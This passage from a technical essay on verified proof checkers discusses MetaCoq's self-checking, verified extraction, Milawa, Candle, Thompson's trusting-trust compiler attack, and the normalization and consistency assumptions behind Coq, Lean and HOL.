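In 2020 the checker could not check itself, as Sozeau and colleagues say, because it did not handle modules or template polymorphism. Their 2024 version had the same gaps. The 2025 talk's picture of the finished system includes a command for checking `infer`, the checker's own type-inference function. This would be a full self-check, because `infer` returns evidence with every type it infers, so checking that it has its declared type amounts to checking that it is correct.

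A successful self-check, in which V accepts P, can't establish that V is correct, because a faulty V might accept P by mistake. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything would accept a proof of its own correctness. Success does show that two separately written programs, K and V, agree about P, which is the same kind of evidence that any other K′ would provide.

A failed self-check would tell us more. If P is valid, V is complete as well as correct, and a complete checker accepts P. A rejection would therefore mean that P is invalid, that the compiled V doesn't behave like the function in Coq, or that one of the assumptions about the logic is false. (It could also mean that the machine ran out of memory.)

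### Erasing types and proofs

The function in Coq carries a great deal of material that its proof needs and its computation doesn't. An extractor therefore begins with erasure, which replaces every type and every proof with a dummy symbol □. Sozeau and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a number x and a proof H that 4 divides x, and returns x/2. The division function wants a proof that 2 divides x, which a lemma derives from H. In slightly simplified notation, erasure turns

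λx:ℕ. λH:(4 divides x). div x 2 (lemma H)

into

λx. λ_. div x 2 □.

The same thing happens to the checker. Its conversion test returns only "yes" or "no", without the proof that came with each answer in Coq. Erasure also removes conditions on the input. In Coq, calling `infer` requires a proof that the context Γ is well formed. The erased program doesn't require one, so it will run on a malformed context, where the theorem guarantees nothing about the answer. The surrounding code therefore has to check the context first.

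Coq's ordinary extractor translates the erased program into OCaml, whose type system can't express everything Coq's can. Where the types don't fit, the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, which tells the OCaml compiler to accept an expression at whatever type is needed. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) points out that a mistake in the extractor could therefore produce OCaml code that is not type-safe. It describes a subtler failure as unlikely, where the code compiles and passes its tests but is occasionally wrong.

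MetaCoq's development fits this view. The first attempt to extract the checker produced code that OCaml rejected, so the failure was at least visible. Sozeau and colleagues worked around it by rewriting the return type of the conversion algorithm, and they took the failure as a reason to verify erasure itself.

One would like to prove that evaluating and then erasing gives the same result as erasing and then evaluating. This is false. Take the term

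(λX:Type. (1, λx:X. x)) Type.

The term evaluates to the pair (1, λx:Type. x). The second component is a function from types to types, so erasing the pair gives (1, □). If we erase first, we get (λX. (1, λx. x)) □, which evaluates to (1, λx. x). The leftover function is harmless, but the two results differ.

Following earlier work by Pierre Letouzey, who wrote Coq's extractor, the team replaced the erasure function with a relation that lets a term keep parts that could have been erased. The theorem then holds: if t evaluates to v and t erases to t′, then t′ evaluates to some v′ to which v erases. Results such as numbers, Booleans, or a checker's plain yes or no contain nothing to erase, so the erased program returns exactly the original value.

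### From erased code to machine code

Erasure translates a program into λ□, a small untyped language. One route from there uses the OCaml compiler. OCaml has no formal specification, so *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* defines a semantics for Malfunction, an untyped language close to the compiler's intermediate code, and targets that instead. The other route uses CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq), which compiles Rocq to a subset of C called Clight, and then CompCert, a verified C compiler.

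| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Rocq function to λ□ | Verified |
| λ□ to Malfunction | Verified, except for coinductive data |
| Malfunction to machine code | Unverified; uses the OCaml compiler and runtime |
| λ□ to Clight (CertiRocq) | Large parts verified, others in progress |
| Clight to assembly (CompCert) | Verified, except for the pass that expands some pseudo-instructions |
| Assembly to executable | Unverified assembler and linker |

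According to the announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the guarantee for the OCaml route covers closed programs that use no axioms and return simple data such as Booleans or lists of numbers. Users run an extractor that has extracted itself. Most extracted programs also call handwritten OCaml code. For this case, Tabareau and colleagues describe a separate argument, which covers functions on simple data and needs a proof that the compiled functions leave mutable memory alone. The user still has to supply a correct interface file, which declares the types of the extracted functions for OCaml.

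The fourth row is worded cautiously because of CertiRocq. This route's proof has gaps, but the software runs, and CertiRocq's repository already contains a version of MetaRocq's checker that CertiRocq compiled. Using CompCert doesn't remove the dependence on OCaml either. CompCert is itself a Coq program, and its developers build the executable with Coq's ordinary extractor and the OCaml compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination and Loop-Invariant Code Motion* (2021) lists both among the things a CompCert user has to trust, along with Coq's implementation, the code that handles command-line options, and the front end that reads ordinary C. Anyone who compiles the verified checker with CompCert therefore depends indirectly on the unverified extractor. Re-extracting CompCert with the verified extractor would remove that dependence, but not the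 one on the OCaml compiler.

### Milawa, Candle and Metamath Zero

Some other provers have proofs that reach the machine code, or aim to. Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 dissertation *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, has a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. Its initial checker accepts only the primitive steps of a simple logic of recursive functions. Proofs in such steps are very long, so Davis wrote ten more checkers, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before. The last accepts whole stages of rewriting and induction. Before Milawa can switch from checker n to checker n + 1, checker n must accept a proof of

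accept<sub>n+1</sub>(p, A) → □A,

where □A here means that A has a proof in primitive steps. Switching makes proofs shorter but doesn't add any theorems. Compared with MetaCoq, the great advantage is at the bottom of the chain, where there is a program that a person can read.

The chain also depends on the logic being sound. □A is a $\Sigma_1$ sentence, so a consistent but unsound logic could prove that A has a primitive proof when it has none. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2014), Davis and Magnus Myreen used HOL4, a separate prover in the LCF tradition, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's source code follows it. They combined this with an earlier proof about Jitawa, a Lisp runtime of 7,500 lines of x86 machine code, to prove that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on Jitawa. Readers must still trust HOL4, the formal model of the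 x86 processor, the operating system and the hardware.

Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, is a verified version of HOL Light. It builds on the formalisation of higher-order logic by Ramana Kumar and colleagues, which Sozeau credits with giving HOL provers a guarantee that dependent type theories lacked. The Candle team proved in HOL4 that every theorem the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, given a set-theoretic assumption. HOL Light users write ML programs that run alongside the kernel, so the proof also has to show that no such program can create a theorem without using the kernel's inference rules.

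CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, compiles Candle's source to machine code. CakeML's developers also verified it in HOL4. They had HOL4 evaluate the compiler on its own source code, step by step, inside the logic. This produced a theorem that contains the bytes of the compiled compiler, so they needed no extractor. Korban (2025) pursues the same idea in *Bootstrapping a verified compiler for an imperative language in Rocq* and gives the absence of extraction as its advantage. Candle's users still rely on HOL4, the processor model, and a little code for input and output.

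Carneiro's Metamath Zero takes the opposite approach and keeps the checker as simple as possible, so that it becomes feasible to verify the executable. It can check the main Metamath library of set theory in under 200 milliseconds. The plan is to prove in Metamath Zero itself, from Peano arithmetic and a formal model of x86, that the executable accepts only what is derivable in the logic. Carneiro lists the system among self-verification efforts, but the 2019 paper presents this proof as a goal, not a result. Once the proof is complete, the checker could check it, with the limits described above for V. Those limits matter less here because the checker is small enough for other people to write their own and compare. A reader would still have to trust the processor model, the hardware and Peano arithmetic.

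### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why clean source code is not enough to make a program trustworthy. He altered a C compiler so that it inserted a master password when it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. He then compiled this version, installed it, and restored the original source. Every compiler built from that clean source still contained both alterations.

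The same attack would work on a proof assistant. The OCaml compiler is written in OCaml, and its source distribution includes a precompiled copy used to build it. A doctored copy could recognise the source of Coq's kernel and add a branch that accepts any term containing a certain name. The compiled kernel would then accept a proof of False, even though MetaCoq's theorem would still be true and the source code would be unchanged. The OCaml compiler's clean record with Coq is evidence only about accidental errors, because Thompson's attack is designed not to show up in ordinary use.

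When a theorem is about a program's bytes, as Candle's is, a doctored compiler can't add instructions to the program without producing different bytes from those in the theorem. But HOL4 checked the proof of that theorem, and an ordinary ML compiler built HOL4. An attacker would have to doctor that compiler so that HOL4 accepts a false theorem about doctored bytes. This is much harder, but no proof inside HOL4 can rule it out.

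David A. Wheeler proposed a practical defence called diverse double-compiling. One compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler doesn't contain the trap and compilation is deterministic, the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. If it does contain the trap, the two differ unless the unrelated compiler contains it too.

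The hardware can go wrong in the same way. In 2019, Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended the proofs to a simple processor that runs CakeML programs, but only down to its description in the hardware language Verilog. The tools that turn such a description into a circuit are also unverified.

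## List the assumptions: normalization and the guard condition

Even a perfect kernel on perfect hardware checks only that a conclusion follows from the user's assumptions. In 2020, the MetaCoq developers assumed several properties of Coq's logic, and they have since proved most of them. The most important one they still assume is normalization.

### Finding what a proof assumes

An axiom in Coq is a constant with a type but no definition. Once a user has declared it, the kernel accepts it as a proof of that type. The axiom may be in a library that the reader has never opened, so Coq's `Print Assumptions` command lists the axioms it finds in a proof and in everything the proof uses. The equivalent in Lean is `#print axioms`. An example on Lean's website uses it to show that a short proof generated by a tactic relies on three axioms.

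Some assumptions are hypotheses of the theorem rather than axioms. Suppose N states that a logic is normalizing and C states that a checker is correct. A developer can declare N as an axiom and prove C, or prove N → C with no axioms. The mathematical work is the same, but `Print Assumptions` lists N only if it is an axiom. Otherwise, readers have to notice N in the statement of the theorem. Lennon-Bertrand uses hypotheses, which Coq fills in automatically where it can, to track which properties of the logic each theorem needs.

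`Print Assumptions` lists axioms but not the rules that the kernel applies, so it reported nothing for the proof of False that a faulty guard condition allowed until Rocq 9.2.0. The command itself is also unverified. A comment in Coq's source describes one of the command's steps as "probably slightly incorrect", but adds that this shouldn't be critical.

### What MetaCoq assumes

Sozeau and colleagues introduced some of their assumptions in 2020 with the keyword `Axiom` and others with `Conjecture`. Coq treats the two words alike.

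| Assumption in 2020 | Meaning | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | No well-typed term can compute forever | Axiom |
| Guard condition | The test for recursive definitions gives a yes or no that later computation doesn't overturn | Axiom |
| Type preservation | A term keeps its type as it computes | Theorem, with an exception for coinductive types |
| Validity | If t has type T, then T is itself a legitimate type | Theorem |
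| Principality | Every typeable term has a smallest type | Theorem |
| Strengthening | Removing an unused variable from the context doesn't affect typing | Theorem |
| Proof irrelevance | Any two proofs of the same proposition are equal | Apparently no longer an assumption |

MetaCoq's README for Coq 8.11 already lists validity and principality as results. Strengthening, the seemingly trivial property that an unused variable can be dropped from the context, was hard to prove directly because a typing derivation can pass through types that mention the variable even if the final term and type don't. Sozeau reports that the proof became easy with Lennon-Bertrand's bidirectional rules, which keep such types out of the derivation.

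The exception for type preservation reflects a real defect in Coq's logic, a layer 3 failure that the developers knew about and accepted. Coinductive types contain data that may be infinite, such as endless streams. When Giménez added them to Coq in the 1990s, he gave up type preservation to keep type checking decidable. The MetaCoq theorem therefore excludes derivations that perform dependent case analysis on these types. Sozeau notes that a newer form of coinductive types, which programs can only observe through projections, doesn't have the problem.

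In 2021, Sozeau called normalization the only axiom in the development. Taken literally, this means that proof irrelevance was no longer assumed, although he doesn't say how it was removed. The correctness of the guard checker was still assumed, but he counts it as part of the normalization assumption, so MetaCoq has one axiom or several depending on how one counts. The list hasn't become shorter since then. Rocq Prover's *rocq-metarocq-pcuic* (2026), the package page for the current release, lists confluence and type preservation among the proved results, while the README that Gitpedia mirrors still describes normalization as a postulate.

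### How the checker uses normalization

Coq only accepts recursive functions that always return an answer. It enforces this by requiring each recursive call to have a structurally smaller argument. For example, Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, define addition by

add 0 n = n,
add (S m) n = add m (S n),

where S m is the successor of m. The first argument loses one S at each call, so the recursion must end. The guard condition is the test that recognises such definitions.

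A conversion checker doesn't fit this pattern because it has to evaluate terms to compare them, and a term can grow during evaluation. A short expression for 2 to the power 20 becomes a numeral with about a million successors. The developers therefore needed something other than the term to shrink at each step, and they chose the proof that the term can't be evaluated forever.

The definition they use goes as follows. A term is accessible if every term it can reach in one computation step is accessible. A final form is accessible straight away, since it has no next step. A term that can only step to final forms is then accessible too, and so on. A term with an infinite computation is never accessible, because the definition has no starting point for it. A proof that t is accessible is thus a tree with t at the root and a branch for each possible step, and every path through the tree is finite.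 The axiom provides such a tree for every well-typed term:

if t is well-typed, then t is accessible.

The checker receives t together with its tree. When it steps from t to u, it continues with the branch for u, which is a smaller tree, so Coq accepts the recursion. The actual measure is slightly more complicated because the checker also moves into the parts of a term without computing anything. The tree then stays the same, but the checker's position in the term must advance. A term has finitely many positions, so this can't continue forever either.

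Without the axiom there is no tree, and Coq would not accept the checker as a total function. Because the checker is defined by recursion on the tree, theorems that have nothing to do with termination also depend on the axiom, including the theorem that the checker's "yes" answers are right.

The extracted OCaml program doesn't contain the tree, because erasure removes proofs. If the axiom were false, the program would therefore probably loop on some inputs and work on the rest. But the theorem about the program could become worthless. If Coq could prove that some well-typed term computes forever, then Coq with the axiom would prove False, from which it could prove any checker correct.

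### From normalization to consistency

Normalization, together with the properties that MetaCoq has proved, implies that the logic is consistent, meaning that no term without free variables proves False in an environment without axioms.

1. By normalization, t computes to a final form v.
2. By type preservation, v also has type False.
3. A final form is either complete or stuck. A complete one is a function, a type, or a constructor with its arguments. A stuck one is waiting for the value of a variable or an axiom. Here there are no variables or axioms, so v is complete.
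4. A function has a function type, and a type belongs to a universe. By confluence, neither a function type nor a universe is convertible with False. So v must start with a constructor of False.
5. False has no constructors, so t can't exist.

The developers formalised this result, which MetaCoq's README lists as consistency under the assumption of strong normalization. "Strong" means that computation always ends, whatever order its steps are taken in.

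So Coq proves that if PCUIC is normalizing, then PCUIC is consistent. If it also proved normalization, it would prove PCUIC's consistency. According to Sozeau and colleagues, PCUIC has the same logical power as Coq, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Coq would then be inconsistent. They concede in a footnote that they know of no precise statement of Gödel's theorem for Coq's logic. But the theorem holds for Heyting arithmetic, the constructive counterpart of Peano arithmetic, and Coq's logic contains Heyting arithmetic, so the lack of a precise statement probably doesn't affect the argument.

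Tan and Forster give a very short example of what the guard condition keeps out. With the check switched off, Coq accepts

boom : ℕ → False,
boom n = boom n.

Then boom 0 is a proof of False. The derivation above fails at the first step, because boom 0 keeps computing to itself and never reaches a final form.

Gödel's theorem applies only to the logic as a whole. Sozeau writes that one can hope to prove the consistency of a theory with n universes in a theory with n + 1. Coq has infinitely many universes, but any single proof uses finitely many. Coq might therefore prove normalization for each fragment with a fixed number of universes, but not the general statement that covers all fragments.

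### What a checker can do without normalization

Motivated by the Gödelian limit, Lennon-Bertrand (2025) examines how much of a checker's correctness can be proved without normalization, and finds that most of it can. For "yes" answers, he needs only injectivity of the type constructors, which includes the properties that equal function types have equal parts and that types of different kinds, such as a function type and the natural numbers, are never equal.

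The "no" answers need similar properties for terms. Suppose the checker compares S t with S u and finds that t and u aren't convertible. Answering "no" is correct only if S t and S u aren't convertible either. They can't be, because then their predecessors would be convertible too, and the predecessors compute to t and u.

Stuck terms are harder. If f is a variable, then f t and f u can't compute any further at the top, and no predecessor function recovers t and u. Lennon-Bertrand therefore needs a separate property, that two stuck terms are convertible only if their parts are. This holds in his version of Martin-Löf type theory but fails for some types in real systems. If f returns a member of a type whose members all count as equal, such as any statement in Rocq's universe SProp, then f t and f u are convertible whatever t and u are. He expects his method to extend to Rocq, Lean and Agda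 in general, but his proof doesn't cover these cases.

Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a system proving these injectivity properties about itself, because they don't imply logical consistency. They imply that some types are unequal, which is a much weaker claim than that False has no proof. In MetaCoq, for example, the confluence proof behind the injectivity result doesn't use the normalization axiom. Lennon-Bertrand's own proofs rely on stronger assumptions, because they mostly use a technique that also yields normalization, with the help of additional universes.

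He had to write the checker differently from MetaCoq's to make these results possible. His program is a description of its recursive calls, which Coq accepts without a termination proof. A user can run it with a limit on the depth of recursion, and if it finishes, the correctness theorem applies to the answer.

Proving that a checker's answers are correct does not show that it ever answers. Lennon-Bertrand therefore also proves that his checker accepts whenever its comparison rules lead to a successful result. That leaves only termination, which requires a strong form of normalization that covers a term's type and subterms as well as the term itself.

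Whether a checker terminates depends partly on its algorithm. Suppose A is a type whose evaluation never ends, and x is a variable of type A. A checker that ignores types can compare x with itself and return "yes" immediately, while one that evaluates the type first will run forever. Both are correct whenever they return a result, but proving that they agree requires normalization.

The missing termination theorem matters little to someone relying on an accepted proof, because the checker has already stopped. It matters more to someone whose valid proof is still being checked, because they can't tell a long computation from an endless one. But the consistency argument was also based on normalization, and Lennon-Bertrand's results don't provide another basis for it.

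### Normalization proofs for smaller theories

In *Coq in Coq*, Barras and Werner verified a checker for the Calculus of Constructions in the 1990s. The calculus has dependent functions and a universe of propositions that may quantify over all propositions, but no built-in data types. They first assumed normalization as an axiom, as MetaCoq does, to see whether verifying the program was feasible. They then proved normalization and extracted an OCaml type checker that formed the core of a small proof checker.

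The difficulty in such a proof is that a term can compute forever although all its parts are in final form. The standard example is (λx. x x) (λx. x x), which computes to itself. This term has no type in the Calculus of Constructions, so the proof must use the typing rules to exclude it. Barras and Werner assign to each type T a set ⟦T⟧ of terms that all normalize. In the simplest case, a term f belongs to ⟦A → B⟧ if

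f u ∈ ⟦B⟧ for every u ∈ ⟦A⟧.

The next step is to show that every term of type T belongs to ⟦T⟧. Applications, where a naive induction fails, are now easy. If f is in ⟦A → B⟧ and u is in ⟦A⟧, then f u is in ⟦B⟧ by definition, and so it normalizes.

In the Calculus of Constructions, ⟦T⟧ can ignore any terms that occur inside T, which makes the proof much simpler. In Coq, however, a function can return the type ℕ for the input 0 and the type False for every other input. Determining which terms belong to such a type requires computing the input, so ⟦T⟧ can no longer ignore the terms inside T.

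Barras later added inductive types and a hierarchy of universes in his 1999 thesis, but assumed normalization, according to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (Adjedj, Lennon-Bertrand and colleagues, 2023). In unpublished work from 2014, he proved normalization for the Calculus of Constructions with natural numbers and functions that compute types. Sozeau describes Barras's results more generously, as a normalization proof for a calculus with universes, and would like to use them to justify MetaCoq's axiom. The main obstacle is that the two systems handle recursion differently. Barras's system tracks the sizes of data in their types, whereas Coq uses the guard condition. Someone would have to prove that the two approaches match, or change PCUIC. Even then, the proof would need assumptions stronger than Coq's own logic.

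Adjedj and colleagues verified a version of Martin-Löf type theory with dependent functions, pairs, natural numbers, equality, an empty type and one universe. In about 30,000 lines of Coq, they proved that it is normalizing and consistent and that type checking is decidable, and they produced a working checker. They assumed no axioms and used only a modest part of Coq that is essentially Martin-Löf type theory with general inductive types and a few more universes. By their own account, the gap between object theory and meta-theory is now little more than a difference in universes. Gödel's theorem requires some gap, so little of it can still be removed. But the theory they verified is far smaller than PCUIC. It lacks Coq's universe of propositions, user-defined data types and recursive definitions that need a guard condition.

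### Lean computes forever without a contradiction

The argument from normalization to consistency doesn't work in reverse. Lean's logic isn't normalizing, yet Carneiro has a proof that it is consistent if a certain strengthening of set theory is. (The proof was for Lean 3, and he notes that it doesn't directly apply to some features of Lean 4.)

Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found the counterexample to normalization, and Carneiro gives a version in Lean code. Let True′ be the proposition that every proposition implies itself, and let X be the proposition True′ → True′. Both are trivially true. Let id be the function that returns its argument unchanged. For a proposition A with a proof a, define

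om A a = cast (λz. z X id z),

where the function inside has type X and the cast turns it into a proof of A. The cast needs a proof that X = A. One exists because X and A are both true, and Lean has an axiom that equivalent propositions are equal. The term om now has type True′ itself, so one can use it as an argument:

Om = om X id om.

In this case A is X, so the cast goes from X to X. Lean counts any two proofs of the same equation as equal, treats this one as the trivial proof that X equals itself, and drops the cast. What remains is

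(λz. z X id z) om,

which computes to om X id om. That is Om again, so the computation never ends.

Om and boom 0 both compute forever, but only boom 0 makes the system inconsistent, because it proves False, whereas Om proves True′, which is true. Consistency depends on which types have members, whereas normalization depends on how those members behave when evaluated.

The loop can still affect ordinary statements. Carneiro constructs an expression that should equal 1 but can't be evaluated without first evaluating Om, and shows that Lean's test for whether it equals 1 doesn't terminate. A user is unlikely to write such an expression by accident. The official kernel stops many long computations with timeouts and depth limits, and Carneiro's own checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. That has been enough for all of Mathlib. He adds that proving Lean's checker terminates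 would be impossible, since the logic doesn't terminate, and that his consistency proof doesn't depend on termination.

### How the guard condition can mislead

MetaCoq treats the guard condition as a black box, but in 2020 its developers explicitly assumed that a definition the guard condition accepts is still accepted after it reduces. Otherwise, a well-typed term could become ill-typed. A second black box decides which data types are acceptable. In slides from 2019, Sozeau and colleagues also required that the tests' results be preserved under substitution and that the tests ensure normalization. The assumption therefore concerns a specification that a guard condition should meet, and nobody has proved that the code in Coq's kernel meets it.

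The slides also describe a plan for reducing the assumption. Type theorists usually study systems in which all recursion goes through eliminators. For example, the eliminator for natural numbers takes a value for 0 and a rule for getting from n to n + 1, so its recursion ends by construction. The developers would assume normalization only for this better-understood system and then prove it for Coq's guard condition. Tan and Forster are working towards such a formalisation. The work is slow because several people have extended and repaired the guard checker since the 1990s, and no exact specification of it exists apart from the code.

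Lean's kernel uses eliminators and has no guard condition. Carneiro points out that this avoids a known source of bugs, but that generating the eliminators is also complicated. He thinks it is too early to say which design is simpler. The Lean bug fixed in July 2026 was in the part of the kernel that processes nested data types.

An assumption can also look safe until someone adds an axiom. Sozeau mentions that univalence, an axiom by which equivalent types are equal, violated an implicit assumption of Coq's guard checker. A small example with propositional extensionality, the axiom about equivalent propositions that Lean uses above, shows how this can happen. Define a proposition T with a single constructor

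c : (False → T) → T.

There is always a function from False to T, because it never receives an input. So False → T is true, and by applying c we find that T is true as well. By extensionality, the two propositions are equal. Call the proof of this equation e. For any f of type False → T, we can then rewrite f along e and get a member of T, which we can write as e(f). Now define

con : T → False,
con (c f) = con (e(f)).

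Since f is a part of c f, it counts as smaller than c f. Older versions of the guard condition relied on the assumption that rewriting doesn't change this, so they accepted the definition. But f is a function and e(f) is a member of T, and nothing guarantees that e(f) is smaller than c f. Applying con to any member of T gives a proof of False.

The hidden assumption is reasonable as long as equal types have the same structure, because rewriting then leaves the data unchanged. Extensionality and univalence create equations between types with different structures. Neither axiom is at fault on its own. Eliminators would never have allowed con.

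The computation in this failure terminates. Coq unfolds a recursive definition only when its argument starts with a constructor, and e(f) is stuck because e comes from an axiom and has no definition. So con (c f) computes to con (e(f)) and stops. The proof that normalization implies consistency doesn't apply, because its third step requires an environment without axioms. `Print Assumptions` would list extensionality, which most readers would consider harmless, but not the guard condition. Coq's developers have since restricted how data still counts as "smaller" when a program rewrites it. The guard checker bug that VulnCheck credits to Leray and Brossard, found in 2026, also involved rewriting along an equality.

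## Weigh the case for the logic: consistency and soundness

MetaCoq's developers proved that Coq's logic is consistent if it is normalizing, but because of Gödel's theorem they cannot prove normalization in Coq itself. Users of Coq, Lean or HOL Light therefore have to judge the logic on other grounds. They can rely on its reputation, look for a consistency proof in a stronger theory, or dispute the usual formal statement of consistency. Even a convincing case for consistency does not show that the theorems are true.

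### Leaving the logic to the logicians

Verifying a checker means comparing its code with a list of rules, and the result doesn't depend on whether the rules are consistent. One can therefore verify the checker and leave the rules to logicians, who have studied such systems for a century. As Paulson points out, even sceptics who write their own checker must still trust "the logical calculus itself".

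Paulson (2021), in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, argues that incompleteness is no obstacle to formalising mathematics. Gödel showed that Hilbert's programme of proving strong systems, such as set theory, consistent in weak ones, such as Peano arithmetic, could not succeed. But nobody would use a formal system F without already believing it consistent, so Paulson thinks it is easy to motivate a further axiom that implies F's consistency, provided the axiom is not too strong. A proof assistant can add that axiom too.

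Everyday use provides some evidence that F is consistent. Constable (2016), in *FOM comment*, reproduces a message in which Paulson says that a user gains confidence from the system's "stubborn refusal to prove something" when the set-up contains even a tiny error. This is good evidence that no contradiction lies close to ordinary work, but much weaker evidence against one that someone could reach only by a long and contrived construction.

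The MetaCoq developers also leave the logic's consistency to others. Sozeau writes that, in principle, one should verify the foundations, the implementation and its compilation. He says MetaCoq concentrates on the last two because the important fragments of Coq's theory already have accepted consistency proofs, while most of the trouble has come from the implementation. This division of work is sensible, but the trusted theory base also contains the guard condition. Logicians have examined universes and inductive types closely, but the confidence this gives doesn't extend to the guard checker, where most of the Rocq bugs of 2026 were.

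Older HOL systems had a similar weak spot. Their core was Alonzo Church's theory of types from 1940, which logicians knew well, but the systems also had a rule for adding definitions. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, reports that early versions of this rule let a definition mention a type variable that didn't occur in the type of the new constant. A small example shows why this is fatal. Define a Boolean constant c by

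c = (∀x y : α. x = y),

which states that the type α has at most one member. A type variable stands for any type, so the rules allow us to replace α. With a one-element type, we get c = true. With the Booleans, we get c = false. So true = false, although every rule of Church's original theory is in order.

### Harrison's two proofs for HOL Light

A consistency proof usually constructs a model, which assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term of that type. The proof then shows that each rule of inference derives only true statements from true statements. Since False is false in the model, no derivation can end in False.

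Harrison did this for HOL Light in 2006, within HOL Light itself. The logic has two basic types, the Booleans and the individuals, and a function type A → B for any types A and B. It has ten rules of inference and three axioms. Only the axiom of infinity matters here. It states that some function from individuals to individuals never sends two individuals to the same one, yet misses at least one. For example, the function n ↦ n + 1 on the natural numbers never reaches 0.

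HOL can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison therefore proved two neighbouring results. In the first he weakened the object theory, and in the second he strengthened the meta-theory:

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL without infinity),
HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL).

The new axiom, I, provides a type that is larger than the natural numbers. If a set is smaller than this type, so is the set of all its subsets. For HOL without infinity, Harrison needed no such axiom, because the natural numbers already have this property. A set smaller than ℕ is finite, and a finite set has finitely many subsets. The model construction relies only on this property, so he could use almost the same proof text for both results.

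Harrison did not stop at a textbook version of the rules. He copied the kernel's OCaml functions into the logic as closely as he could, including the awkward function that replaces type variables. Consider

λx:bool. (x:α).

In HOL Light, variables with different types are different variables, so the x in the body isn't the x that the λ introduces. This is a constant function, and for any argument t the kernel can prove

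(λx:bool. (x:α)) t = (x:α).

If the kernel replaces α with bool without renaming the bound variable, the two variables become the same and the constant function turns into the identity function. The left side is now t, while the right side is still a free variable x, so every Boolean equals every other. The kernel's actual substitution function detects the clash and renames the bound variable.

Harrison says that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had been of this kind, and that they led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. His first result therefore covers most of what worried him, even though HOL without infinity is too weak for ordinary mathematics. It is also a different kind of theorem from MetaCoq's, because he compared the copied functions with a model rather than a written specification. His reason is that even an abstract definition of substitution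 is complicated enough to get wrong, whereas its effect in the model is fairly simple. He allows that an abstract specification between the code and the model could usefully separate concerns.

Harrison left out the rules for definitions, so his theorem does not cover the error with c. Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens later included them. They stated soundness under the assumption that some type has a membership relation satisfying the axioms of set theory, rather than adding an axiom to the meta-theory. The two approaches differ mainly in presentation, because a reader must still believe that such a type can exist to conclude that the logic is sound.

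### HOL with infinity certifies HOL without it

*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) examines where the stronger meta-theory becomes necessary. The meta-theory is Isabelle/HOL, which has an axiom of infinity. The object theory is Church's type theory, which they define as data inside Isabelle/HOL, with or without an axiom of infinity.

Without infinity, a model with a single individual is enough. Its types have the following sizes:

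- individuals: 1
- Booleans: 2
- functions from Booleans to Booleans: 2² = 4
- functions from those functions to Booleans: 2⁴ = 16

The model has a single individual, and every type in it is finite. All fifteen of the object theory's rules preserve truth in this model, so Isabelle/HOL proves the theory consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a theory with such a model can't include arithmetic.

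The same argument fails for the axiom of infinity. A function from a finite set to itself that never sends two members to the same place must reach every member, so the axiom is false in every finite model. If the individuals are the natural numbers, the model needs values in ℕ, the subsets of ℕ, the sets of those subsets, and so on. Isabelle/HOL has a type for each of these levels, but the model is a single function that takes terms of all object types to their values. A function in Isabelle/HOL has one result type, so that type must hold every level. Every type that a user can construct in Isabelle/HOL comes from ℕ by finitely many steps, so under the standard interpretation it is too small to hold them all, and Isabelle/HOL cannot prove otherwise.

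Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that no construction can succeed, even one that avoids the tower. The object theory with infinity and choice can reproduce the core of Isabelle/HOL, so proving it consistent in Isabelle/HOL would amount to Isabelle/HOL proving its own consistency. They haven't formalised this step of the argument.

The consistency proof seems to need only modest extra strength. It assumes one type with a notion of "small" collection and requires, among other things, that the subsets of a small collection also form a small collection. It shows that the sets in the model all lie within finitely many power-set steps of ℕ, with each new function type adding at most three steps. Zermelo's set theory already contains these sets, and it is weaker than today's standard theory, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), which succeeded it. But the only example given of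 a type with the required properties comes from Paulson's formalisation of ZFC, so Isabelle has checked consistency relative to HOL with ZFC added. The claim that Zermelo's theory suffices is an informal reading of the proof.

Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove the consistency of some theories that have only infinite models. One example is the set of sentences "there are at least n individuals" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these sentences, and a large enough finite model satisfies all of those, so no contradiction can follow. This argument doesn't work for the axiom of infinity, which is a single sentence that no finite model satisfies. Given the consistency of that sentence, however, plain Isabelle/HOL can construct a countable model of it without a larger universe.

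### Universes need inaccessible cardinals

Type theories need far larger models than HOL. In Lean, for example, one can define a family of types by recursion on a number:

F 0 = ℕ,
F (n + 1) = F n → Prop.

F 1 is the type of properties of numbers, F 2 is the type of properties of those properties, and so on. The pairs (n, x) with x in F n also form a type, in the same universe as ℕ. This type contains every level of the tower, which no single type in Isabelle/HOL could do. A set that models the universe must therefore be closed under power sets and under unions of families of its members.

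Set theorists get such sets from inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if one can't reach it from below by taking power sets or by combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ. The sets that appear below stage κ of the set-theoretic hierarchy then form a model of ZFC. As Paulson notes, set theory cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then have a model of itself, and so a proof of its own consistency. The existence of each inaccessible cardinal is therefore an additional assumption.

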